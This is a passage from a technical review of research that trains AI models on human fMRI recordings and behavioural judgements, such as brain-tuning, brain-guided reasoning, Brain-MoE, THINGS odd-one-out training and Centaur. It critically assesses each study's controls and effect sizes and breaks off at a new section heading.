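In 2019, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe fine-tuned BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a book. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva extended the method to speech models in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) and named it brain-tuning. Speech models already predicted activity in the brain's language regions, but earlier work had traced most of that match to the sounds of words and little to their meaning. Moussa and colleagues hoped that training on brain data would help the models capture meaning.

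The researchers started from three speech models with about 90 million parameters each. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT had learned by filling in masked stretches of audio, while Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. They used only Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound. The brain data came from eight people who each lay in a scanner and listened to 27 podcast stories totaling 6.4 hours.

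Moussa and colleagues matched each brain image to the audio the person had just heard, allowing for the slow blood response. The speech model processed that audio, and a new linear layer used the model's average output to predict the response of each of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. These steps resemble those of an encoding model, but the squared error of the predictions also adjusted the speech model's transformer layers. The researchers trained a separate version of each model for each person on 24 stories, stopped when predictions for two more stories no longer improved, and kept the last story for testing.

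On the test story, the tuned versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in language regions about 30% better than the originals did. Whisper did not improve significantly. To find out what the match depended on, the researchers removed from each model's activity everything that a simple feature of the sound, such as the sequence of phonemes, could predict. They then measured the percentage drop in the brain score:

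impact = 100 × (*B*ₒ − *B*ᵣ) / *B*ₒ

Here *B*ₒ is the original score and *B*ᵣ is the score after removing the feature. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the impact is 75%, so three quarters of the match depended on that feature. Brain-tuning lowered the impact of sound features in language regions for all three models, including Whisper.

### Brain recordings or a text model

Moussa and colleagues tested whether training the models to predict brain activity had also made them more useful. The tests covered transcription, word and phoneme recognition, two tasks involving whole sentences or requests, and emotion recognition. The tuned models beat the originals on everything except emotion recognition, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Whisper improved a lot, but from a low starting point, since its original encoder, tested without the decoder, often did little better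 than always giving the most common answer.

The controls make two of the usual explanations for the gain unlikely. Models tuned on brain recordings whose blocks of time had been shuffled generally did worse than the original models, so the gain doesn't come from fitting just any fMRI data. Further training on the audio of the stories barely changed performance, so the extra audio isn't responsible.

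It is harder to show that the useful information had to come from a brain. Moussa and colleagues tried replacing the brain recordings with the internal activity of Whisper Medium, a larger speech model, and the brain data generally worked better. But when they used the activity of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, performance improved on the two tasks that brain-tuning had helped most. They take this as evidence that brain-tuning teaches meaning, since text models are rich in it. However, one of the two tasks is detecting phonemes, which does not obviously test meaning. The overlap also suggests that text-model activity could replace the brain recordings.

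Moussa and Toneva tested that possibility in a larger follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They mapped everyone's recordings onto a common brain surface and trained one model on three people, each with about 16 hours of data. For each stretch of audio, the model learned to predict each person's response separately. This worked better than predicting the average response, perhaps because averaging removes informative differences between people.

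For people left out of the training, the tuned model matched the original model's best brain score with about a fifth of the usual recordings. With all the recordings, its score was up to 50% higher than the original's. It also predicted the brain activity of 16 listeners from a different data set better than the original did.

The follow-up also measured performance on the phoneme and sentence-type tasks, using different amounts of brain data. Performance on both rose with more recordings, as one would expect if the recordings contain useful information. With the most data, some 48 hours of scans, the brain-tuned model performed about as well on these tasks as a model tuned on the activity of Llama 2, a text model that anyone can download.

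Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, found a similarly small difference on brain prediction itself. They tuned another speech model, WavLM, on 18 to 20 hours of brain recordings from each of three people. Training changed only small added matrices, with 166,000 parameters in total, and the layer that predicts voxels. This improved prediction across the cortex by 12.5%, while tuning on features from LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, improved it by 11.1%. Tuning on the text model's features therefore achieved about nine tenths of the gain, even though brain-tuning trains directly for this measure. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from meaning captured in the brain data but not in LLaMA's features, but a gap of 1.4 percentage points across three people is weak evidence for this.

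Their model learned something that people share, since tuning it on one person improved predictions for each of the other two by at least 7%. The model also seemed to represent word meanings better at the expense of sound. This tradeoff might explain why Moussa and colleagues saw no consistent gain in recognising emotion, which depends heavily on tone of voice.

Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, moved from speech to text and from one language to two. They scanned bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese, then fine-tuned monolingual and multilingual models on the recordings. The tuned models beat the originals at predicting brain activity and on most language tasks, across several languages. The researchers had good reason to expect this because bilingual people seem to use one system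 of meaning for both languages. But extra exposure to text in two languages could also help a model, so the most important comparison is with a model trained on the same stories without the scans.

### Making a language model less brain-like

If brain-like representations help a language model, removing them should make it perform worse. Merlin and Toneva tested this with the reversed error signal described earlier. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the last with about a billion parameters. The brain recordings came from eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading 11 podcast stories.

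The training minimises

total loss = 0.1 × word loss + 10 × brain loss

where the brain loss is minus the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The brain layer reduces this loss by finding information that predicts the scans, and the reversed signal teaches the language model to hide it. The square is there for a reason. Without it, the model could satisfy the training by producing a correlation of −0.5, which contains as much information about the brain as +0.5 and needs only a change of sign to recover it. With the square, the model does best by bringing the correlation to zero.

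Merlin and Toneva compared the less brain-aligned models with their scrambled-scan controls on Holmes, a collection of more than 200 linguistic data sets. For each data set, they trained a small classifier to use the model's internal activity to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation. They repeated the training with six random seeds and counted a win for a model if its average score was significantly higher.

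The less brain-aligned models won less often overall. The table shows the results for each combination of model and text, and for a third model that Merlin and Toneva tuned towards the brain recordings. "Better" means significantly better across all tasks combined.

| Model and text | Less aligned against control | Brain-tuned against control | Brain-tuned against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Control better | Tuned better | No overall advantage reported |
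| BERT, podcast | Control better | Tuned better | Tuned better |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Control ahead (*p* = 0.055) | Tuned better | No overall advantage reported |
| GPT-2, podcast | Inconsistent | Tuned better | Tuned better |
| Llama, Harry Potter | Control better | Tuned better | Tuned better |
| Llama, podcast | Control better | Tuned better | Tuned better |

The inconsistent result for GPT-2 weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The training in that setting significantly lowered brain alignment for only three of the six readers, so there was little reduction to have an effect. The breakdown by type of task is weaker evidence. Averaged over all six settings, the less aligned models won less often in grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse, but no individual difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

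A bigger problem is that the second column of results uses the wrong control for brain-tuning. Merlin and Toneva trained the control to hide information about scrambled scans, and training a model against noise could damage it. The brain-tuned model had no reversed training, so it might do better simply because it avoided that damage. This would fit the last column, where its advantage over the untouched model is less consistent, and Merlin and Toneva report that the untouched model was stronger in some settings. The right control would be a model trained towards scrambled scans.

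Wins also don't measure the size of a difference. With six seeds per model, if scores vary between seeds by 0.2 points, a gap of about 0.26 points is enough for a win, so a model could lose on most of the data sets and still be nearly as good. The seeds vary only the classifier, so they don't capture random variation from tuning the language model.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their results support only the narrower claim that the information a model needs to predict a reader's brain activity overlaps with the information it needs for grammar and meaning. For example, Holmes includes a test of sentence length, which a model may fail simply because it has lost the length information that helps predict fMRI.

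### Steering reasoning with brain activity

Listening to stories exercises language more than reasoning, and the two depend on largely separate brain regions. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) therefore used brain recordings of ten adults solving 70 logic problems. The problems contain invented words so that nobody can answer from general knowledge. For instance, "All blons are pink" and "Ken is a blon" together imply that Ken is pink. Ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored between 71% and 97% on the same problems, while the people averaged 86%.

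The models' activity predicted the responses of reasoning regions at 76% of the noise ceiling. That ceiling was only about 0.26, so the correlation was about 0.20. Much of that correlation came from the difference between syllogisms like the one about Ken and problems about who is taller or faster than whom. Within either type, the models reached about 27% of the ceiling, or a correlation of roughly 0.08.

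Xiao and colleagues used this modest relationship to push models towards the right answer. They first fit a regression *W* that predicts a person's brain response *y* from the model's activity *x*. When the model gets a problem wrong and the person got it right, they change *x* so that its prediction moves closer to *y*. If closeness means squared error, the direction of the change is

*W*ᵀ(*y* − *Wx*)

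Suppose the predicted response of one voxel is 0.5 times one feature of the model plus 0.1 times another. If both features equal 1, the prediction is 0.6. If the recorded response was 1.0, the error is 0.4, and the direction is 0.4 × (0.5, 0.1), or (0.20, 0.04). The method raises the first feature five times as much as the second because the first has five times the weight in predicting the voxel's response. The main version uses the angle between *Wx* and *y* instead of squared error, which gives similar directions.

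This steering corrected every wrong answer in six models, but the test's design makes that result less impressive. The program checked the answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was right, so it needed the answer key. Because the questions were true-or-false, any push strong enough to change a wrong answer also corrected it. A problem also counted as solved if any one of the ten people's recordings worked. Each person's recordings alone succeeded 52% to 86% of the time.

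Random signals and random directions succeeded less often within the same limits, so the brain-derived directions were better at changing answers. But they did not reliably lead to correct answers. When Xiao and colleagues steered the models on problems they had already solved, up to 38% of the answers became wrong. The researchers had expected some of these errors, since a person who answers correctly may still represent the problem less clearly than the model does.

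In a fairer test, which did not require correct answers at the time of use, the researchers averaged the directions that had worked and applied the average to new problems. This improved four of the six models, while random directions did not help. However, the averaged brain directions had been selected using correct answers, and the random ones had not. Random directions that happened to fix the original problems would have made a better comparison.

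#### Fine-tuning and its controls

Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the brain data, so that no steering was needed afterwards. They compared ordinary training on the correct answers with training that also rewarded similarity to the brain responses:

total loss = answer loss − λ × similarity to brain responses

The brain term applied only to problems the model had got wrong, and it used data only from people who had got them right. On new problems with the premises in every possible order, it added an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 6.4.

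The headline gain of 13 points comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a type of logic not included in the training. It is the difference between the best of five brain-guided runs (83.7%) and the best of five ordinary runs (70.5%). The best of five depends heavily on luck, so the average gain is a much better guide to what a developer could expect.

The brain term worked better than two substitutes. Replacing the recordings with random numbers also improved on ordinary training, but by significantly less, so the average contribution of the real recordings is below 2.2 points. Replacing them with codes for the correct answers did no better than random numbers. Neither substitute has the statistical structure of real fMRI. A stricter control would pair each problem with the brain response to a different problem of the same type with the same answer. If that worked equally well, the models would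 be learning from the broad pattern of the recordings and not from how people solved each problem.

In Mistral-7B, the method's benefit persisted when Xiao and colleagues added up to 192 computer-generated problems with answers, though they ran this test with only one random seed. The method also improved five models on a different task, comparing shapes and textures, using recordings from other people. However, the researchers adjusted the method from model to model, which can inflate a gain of 2 points. For three models they left out people whose recordings had steered the models poorly, and for Llama 2 they began the combined training from a model already trained on brain data.

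The models' reasoning improved, but their brain scores, the usual measure of brain alignment, did not consistently rise. Xiao and colleagues explain that they used brain data to correct particular errors, while a brain score covers every problem, including those that people got wrong. Their result is therefore evidence that brain recordings can be a useful training signal, but it does not support the idea that a higher brain score makes a model reason better.

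### One expert for each brain network

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use brain data to organise a model instead of training it to predict brain responses. Their system, Brain-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate divides the work among several modules. A standard map divides the human cortex into seven networks, such as the visual network and one involved in control, and Brain-MoE has one small expert for each.

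The experts sit alongside a frozen model that processes video, sound and text. Each has a matrix *A* that compresses the model's activity *h* to four numbers, and a matrix *B* that expands those four numbers again. At each point where the experts connect, the output becomes

base(*h*) + 4 × (*g*₁*B*₁*A*₁*h* + … + *g*₇*B*₇*A*₇*h*)

where the gate sets the weights *g*, which add up to 1. The gate takes into account a prediction of how strongly each brain network would respond to the same input.

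In the first stage of training, Zhang and colleagues used brain recordings of four people watching *Friends*. They cut the episodes into 8-second clips and labelled each clip with the network whose response stood out most from its usual level. An AI model then wrote a multiple-choice question about the clip to test the ability associated with that network, and a second AI model checked the question. This produced 2,362 questions, and each expert learned only from those for its own network. In the second stage, the researchers froze every *A* matrix and trained the *B* matrices and the gate on part of a public benchmark, then tested the system on the rest.

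The experiments used three base models of 9 to about 100 billion parameters and five benchmarks of sound, music and video understanding. With the brain experts, accuracy was higher than the frozen model's in all 15 combinations, by an average of 6.42 percentage points. Some of this gain came from training on each benchmark. The brain experts scored an average of 3.26 points higher than experts that started from random numbers and went through the same second stage. The brain experts were ahead in 14 combinations and tied in the other, and six of the 15 differences were individually significant after correction for multiple tests.

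But the random experts did not go through the first stage, in which the brain experts were trained on up to 2,362 extra questions about video and sound, written by a capable AI model. That training could account for all 3.26 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the brain grouping from that of the extra training. They propose training other experts on the same questions, sorted at random or by cognitive domain.

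The second of those groupings has a precedent in MiCRo, an earlier system whose designers defined its experts' cognitive domains by hand. If a hand-made division works as well as one from fMRI, developers could borrow the idea of specialised experts from neuroscience without recording anyone's brain activity.

The labels are also noisy. When the researchers labelled the clips twice, using a different pair of people each time, the two labels matched for 35% of clips, compared with 14% by chance. All four people agreed on only 6% of clips. Labels this unstable may still contain some information about the brain, but their instability makes it more likely that most of the gain came from ordinary practice on the questions.

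In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained experts and changed only which expert received each question. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.1 points higher when questions followed the brain labels than when every label was shifted to another network, although the difference was not significant for one of the three models. This result does not isolate the brain's contribution, because the test reused the training questions and the correct label sent each question to the expert trained on it. Any grouping, even an arbitrary one, would produce that kind of advantage.

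They also removed features that predicted brain activity and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing equally active features that predicted it less well. In Qwen3-Omni, removing the more predictive features lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 9 points more. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the extra loss was 1.7 points, and in the other two models it was close to zero.

An earlier choice may also have favoured the brain experts. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of training the second stage and kept the only one in which the brain experts beat the random ones. This was a reasonable way to develop a system, but it makes the brain experts' later wins over random experts less surprising.

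### Size, effect and replication

For each study with a suitable comparison, the table lists the largest model and the non-brain alternative that comes closest to isolating what the brain data added.

| Study | Largest model | Alternative | Advantage of brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | 90 million | Activity of a larger speech model | Better on most tasks |
| Multi-participant follow-up | 90 million | Activity of Llama 2 | None on two tasks with the most data |
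| Vattikonda and colleagues | About 90 million | Activity of LLaMA | 1.4 points, in brain prediction |
| Merlin and Toneva | 1 billion | Scrambled scans | More wins, of unknown size |
| Xiao and colleagues | 72 billion | Random signals | Under 2.2 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | Experts without the first stage | 3.26 points, including extra practice |

The advantage of training on brain data tends to shrink as the alternative training data improve. Brain data clearly beat scrambled recordings and random numbers, which contain nothing useful, but roughly tied with the activity of a good text model. The two studies of large models used weaker alternatives, so their gains are not evidence that brain data work better in larger models.

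Independent replication is limited. Moussa, Merlin and Toneva worked at the same institute. Vattikonda and colleagues, at other universities, repeated Moussa's method of tuning the whole speech model and found that it improved brain prediction about as much as their own method did. This supports the claim that tuning raises brain scores, but the two groups drew on the same collection of podcast recordings. The reasoning results and Brain-MoE each come from one team. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* reports an inconclusive attempt to improve moral reasoning with fMRI.

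### What would settle it for frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger effects in such models. The effects may be smaller because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of their brain experts fell as the base model's accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

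On the other hand, the easiest substitute for brain data may not be available to the strongest models. A small speech model can learn meaning from Llama 2, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. If brain recordings contain something that no text or existing model supplies, they should matter most for the strongest models. The recordings of planning that Mineault and colleagues want would be more likely to contain it than recordings of people hearing stories or watching *Friends*.

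Researchers could start with a family of open models that differ mainly in size and brain-tune all of them on recordings of tasks that the largest one still fails. Each model would need three controls with the same amount of training and tuning: one trained on brain responses paired with the wrong problems, one on the activity of the best available AI model, and one on what the same participants did and said while solving the problems. Researchers could then measure how much each brain-tuned model outperforms its best control. If that advantage holds or grows as the models get larger, a company with access to a frontier system would have a good reason to repeat the experiment on it, but if the advantage disappears, there would be little reason to do so.

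Tests of whether brain data help would have to be large. Suppose brain data remove a tenth of a model's errors. A model that is right 60% of the time would gain 4 percentage points, but one that is right 95% of the time would gain half a point. If the stronger model's versions with and without brain data give different answers on 5% of questions, it would take about 7,700 questions for the half-point gain to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Harder tasks would need fewer questions and would be closer to what developers want to improve.

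The participants' choices and spoken reasoning are also much cheaper to collect than their brain activity, so the recordings would have to add enough to justify the extra cost of scanning.

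## Human judgements and the timing of thought as targets

Behaviour is cheap to record, so researchers can study thousands of people instead of a handful. The Natural Scenes Dataset has brain responses from eight people, while THINGS, a collection of judgements about pictures of objects, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. If answers like these improve an AI model as much as brain recordings do, developers have little reason to pay for scanning. Behaviour also includes how long people take to answer and what they consider before answering, but most research on timing compares already trained models with people instead of training models on the data.

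### How the odd-one-out task trains a model

In the odd-one-out task, someone who is given a lizard, a dog and a leaf and picks the leaf implies that the lizard and the dog are the most similar pair.

A vision model can do the same task, because its internal activity gives a similarity *S* for every pair of pictures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, turn these similarities into probabilities. For pictures *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability that the model treats *a* and *b* as the closest pair is

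*P*(*a*, *b*) = e^*S*(*a*, *b*) / (e^*S*(*a*, *b*) + e^*S*(*a*, *c*) + e^*S*(*b*, *c*))

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the pair people chose. Suppose a model gives lizard and leaf a similarity of 2, because both are green, lizard and dog 1, and dog and leaf 0. The probabilities for these pairs are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If people picked the leaf as the odd one out, they chose lizard and dog as the pair, so the penalty is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. Swapping the two highest similarities would reduce it to 0.4, so training makes the model treat the lizard as more similar to the dog and less similar to the leaf.

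People often disagree about which item in a triplet is the odd one out, and a model trained only on single answers would not learn which triplets are hard. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of all the answers to estimate what share of people would pick each item, and trained the AI model to match those shares.

The 4.7 million human answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets of the 1,854 THINGS pictures. To get more judgements, the researchers used the human data to adjust a large vision model, the teacher, and had it judge 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. The adjustment was a single linear transformation, with a penalty that kept it close to a plain rescaling so that pictures the teacher already treated as similar stayed close together. The teacher's choices matched people's on 61.7% of THINGS test triplets,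 where guessing gives 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 66.7%. The researchers then trained other vision models, the students, on the teacher's judgements.

### Gains on unfamiliar images

The original models distinguished dog breeds well but organised broad categories poorly. One of them placed lizards near plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. On a new test with triplets from very different categories, the original models matched the majority human answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the student models matched it 66% to 69% of the time. The students' scores exceed the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because the test counts the majority answer as correct and individuals often disagree with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general multimodal model, also scored below the students.

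The students also did better at ordinary vision tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activity using one labelled image per category. Across four models and ten data sets, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also rose for every model when the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, the gains reached 9.5 percentage points, comparable to those from methods designed for robustness.

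These results are better than most of the neural regularisers achieved, and on stronger networks. But the comparisons are with the original models, and the students had also learned from a large teacher that was good at vision before it was trained on any human data. The choice of triplets also helped. The researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and usually drew two pictures from one cluster and the third from another, which teaches category structure regardless of who supplies the answers. The cleanest test of the human contribution would be to train the students on the same triplets, using the same teacher's answers from before it was adjusted.

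### When human similarity helps and when it harms

People can judge similarity by what an object is or by how a picture looks, and models trained on the two kinds of judgement gain different abilities. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. For each triplet, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image. All three images usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The data set includes only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed.

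If *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the model's distances from the reference to the two variations, and people chose the variation at *d*₁, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.05 − (*d*₀ − *d*₁))

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.28, the model agrees with people by only 0.02, so it is still penalized by 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet no longer affects training. The researchers trained small adapters in several leading vision models on 13,900 triplets and compared the adapted models with the originals.

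| Task | Comparisons in which human judgements helped |
|---|---|
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Marking out objects in an image | 16 of 20 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs | 7 of 42 |

Many of these comparisons are different measures of the same trained model, so they aren't independent, but the pattern is clear. CLIP, a widely used vision model, ranked the right garment first in 8.6% of searches, up from 4.6%. Classification mostly got worse. DINOv2's accuracy at telling cat and dog breeds apart fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, perhaps because two breeds can look very similar in every way that NIGHTS rewards.

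Sundaram and colleagues suggest that counting improved because many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects. They also trained on an equal number of triplets made from ImageNet labels, without any similarity judgements, and this had almost no effect on counting or garment search. This rules out extra training alone as the cause. It doesn't show whether the gains came from people's judgements or the choice of images, because the ImageNet triplets were not designed to vary in pose or number. A stricter control would keep the NIGHTS images but replace people's judgements with those of an existing model.

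Training on THINGS made counting and garment search worse, although Muttenthaler and colleagues got their gains from the same judgements. One reason may be that THINGS triplets contrast concepts such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and knowing that an elephant is an animal doesn't help with counting. Sundaram and colleagues also tuned the models directly on a small sample of triplets, while Muttenthaler and colleagues limited the adjustment and spread it over millions of new images. Too much training can hurt even with suitable data. Garment search improved quickly with NIGHTS but began to get worse again after about 1,000 steps.

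### The U-shaped result

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, offer a reason why becoming somewhat more human-like might not help. They imagine a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The student asks whether the object is closer to one familiar object or to another, and uses the answers to work out where it belongs. If the two organise the world differently, some answers will mislead the student. Let ε be the share of such questions on which they disagree. Each answer then carries, in bits of useful information,

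*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of questions the student needs grows in proportion to 1/*C*. Disagreement on 10% of questions makes *C* equal to 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many questions as with perfect agreement. At 30% the figure is 8.4 times, and at 50% the answers are useless. Past 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that the teacher is usually "wrong" can reverse every answer. At 90% disagreement the student again needs only 1.9 times as many.

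A label on a training image is also a message from a human teacher, so the theory predicts that models will learn well from a few labels if their alignment with people is high or low, and badly if it is in between. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled images per category from CIFAR-100 and found the predicted U shape, even after allowing for accuracy on ImageNet. The most aligned models did far better than the rest at every number of images tested. Highly aligned models also did better on ImageNet-A and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects.

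The experiment fits the theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst point is 50% agreement, but the experiment placed the middle of the U at the average alignment of the 491 models, which may not correspond to 50% agreement. It is also unclear how an ordinary classifier would learn to reverse what its human labels imply. The evidence for the right-hand side of the U, where more human-like models learn better, is easier to interpret.

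Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning well from little data. "Sufficient" is a strong word for a comparison of finished models, since some other feature of their design or training could have produced both the alignment and the good learning. The U shape also describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that one model would get worse and then better as a developer trained it to be more human-like. It is still a good reason to measure performance at several levels of alignment.

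### The cost of closer agreement

More accurate vision models can also be less human-like before any training on human judgements. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared models with people's judgements of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and stronger regularisation, which usually improve classification, consistently reduced agreement with people. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites similar findings for object recognition. These results make it plausible that training a good model to match human judgements would worsen its performance, but only doing that training can show whether it does.

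E, Du and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, using models that process both images and text. They wanted the models to learn both which object people choose as the odd one out and why. Earlier research had reduced the THINGS answers to 66 dimensions, such as how metallic or how valuable an object is. For each triplet, E and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. If the predicted probability of people pairing a hammer with a spanner is 0.80, and it falls to 0.50 without the metallic dimension but only to 0.70 without any other single dimension, they take "metallic" as the reason. A language model then wrote a short argument based on that dimension, and the models trained on the argument and the answer together.

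To keep the models from forgetting other skills, the researchers mixed 80,000 of these examples with 228,000 general ones, such as captions and questions about images. The table shows percentages before and after training. Agreement is measured against people's choices on new triplets, and the "before" figure is for the original model reasoning step by step. MMMU and MMBench are general tests of answering questions about images.

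| Model | Agreement with people | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 53.4 → 56.8 | 48.4 → 51.6 | 83.0 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 52.3 → 57.0 | 50.7 → 54.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 55.4 → 56.2 | 53.2 → 57.6 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

E and colleagues describe the result as a slight loss of general ability, but scores fell on only one of the two tests, MMBench, and rose by more than 3 points on the other, MMMU. The cause of either change is unclear. About three quarters of the training examples had nothing to do with odd-one-out choices, and these general examples alone might have raised MMMU scores or lowered MMBench scores. The largest model had the smallest gain in human agreement and the largest loss on MMBench.

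The written arguments are also weaker evidence of human reasoning than they look, because the participants only picked pictures and never explained their choices. The dimension comes from a statistical summary of everyone's choices. E and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model sometimes added factual errors or far-fetched associations. The training did achieve something that instructions did not, since telling the smallest model which dimension mattered lowered its agreement with people from 53.4% to 49.0%.

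### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used a much wider range of behaviour than similarity judgements, which concern how people see objects. They trained a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and what the participant has done so far.

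Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the cover stories changed and in some tasks outside its training. These tests of generalisation measure how well Centaur predicts people, so when people choose badly, it must choose badly too to score well. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether training on human choices would make an AI system better at planning or at noticing its own mistakes, the improvements Mineault and colleagues hope to gain from data on human thought.

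Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions reflect human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that the model fits human behaviour without explaining it. They point out that it can repeat back far longer strings of digits than any person, whereas a model of human memory should fail where human memory fails. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that Centaur may rely on a shortcut, since it can predict many of a participant's choices from earlier ones even without a description of the task.

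Suppose people choosing between two slot machines stay with the same machine on 80% of turns. A model taking such a shortcut could always predict a repeat and be right 80% of the time without using any information about wins or losses. To test whether a model has learned more than this, researchers can change the pay-offs or the instructions while keeping the earlier choices the same, and check whether its predictions change as people's choices would.

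Centaur also performed modestly on a different kind of choice. E and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 52.0% of odd-one-out triplets, slightly below the much smaller Qwen models reasoning step by step. They describe both Centaur and the work of Muttenthaler and colleagues as "outcome-level behavioral mimicry". That criticism partly applies to their own method, which pairs human choices with reasons that did not come from people.

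### Behaviour in place of a scanner

Training a model on human behaviour can make its activity more brain-like, even without brain data. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's activity predicted brain recordings better than the original Llama's did. E and colleagues compared one of their models with fMRI from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and found greater similarity after training. Their brain maps show only increases because they replaced the decreases, which they say were close to zero, with a tiny positive number. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that vision models trained on human judgements are better for working out from brain activity what a person is looking at.

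This evidence doesn't show that behaviour contains all the information in a brain recording, but it makes recordings harder to justify for tasks such as recognising objects. Researchers need to compare two copies of one model, tuned on the same pictures and by the same amount, one to match people's similarity judgements and the other to match their brain responses. Both kinds of data already exist for THINGS pictures, so the comparison would require no new brain scans.

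A model whose activity better predicts human brain responses doesn't necessarily behave more like a human, either. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, used fMRI from 32 people playing six simple video games. The activity of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, predicted the players' brain responses better than that of two systems built to learn such games. Yet when the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL for the next move, it chose the same move as the player only 20% to 35% of the time, depending on the game. Picking at random would match 20% to 25% of the time. In the game *chase*, the model did slightly worse than chance.

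### Response times and the length of reasoning

Response times give some indication of how much work went into a choice. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's response times with the length of the reasoning that AI models wrote before answering. The models wrote more where people took longer, both when comparing harder and easier problems of the same kind and when comparing the seven kinds of problem with each other.

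Nobody had trained these models to match human timing, so the match supports the view that human-like effort comes at least partly with the ability to solve problems. It is weak evidence that people and models take the same steps, because a harder problem demands more work from almost any method. For example, multiplying two long numbers takes longer than multiplying two short ones whether a person uses columns, repeated addition or an abacus.

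Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) instead examined what happens inside a language model. A model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and researchers can read off which answer ranks highest after each one. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a person may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield, and Chicago might similarly rank highest in a model's middle layers. Hu and colleagues found that these changes between layers helped predict how people processed the same items, including their accuracy and speed, beyond what the model's final output predicted. This comes closer to comparing how thought unfolds over time, since two models could give Springfield the same final probability after very different results in earlier layers. However, the study only observed models trained in the ordinary way, and a tempting wrong answer could slow down people and models for different reasons.

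Training on judgements can also bring a model closer to human timing. Muttenthaler and colleagues recorded how long people took to pick the odd one out in each triplet. They used these times only for testing, comparing them with each model's uncertainty, which is greatest when the model rates all three pairs as equally similar. For triplets from very different categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 in the original models and about 0.5 in the student models. The students had learned how people's answers split, and people tend to answer more slowly on triplets they disagree about. Much of the information in response times may therefore already be available from the answers, if enough people give them.

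### Do reasoning traces match the brain?

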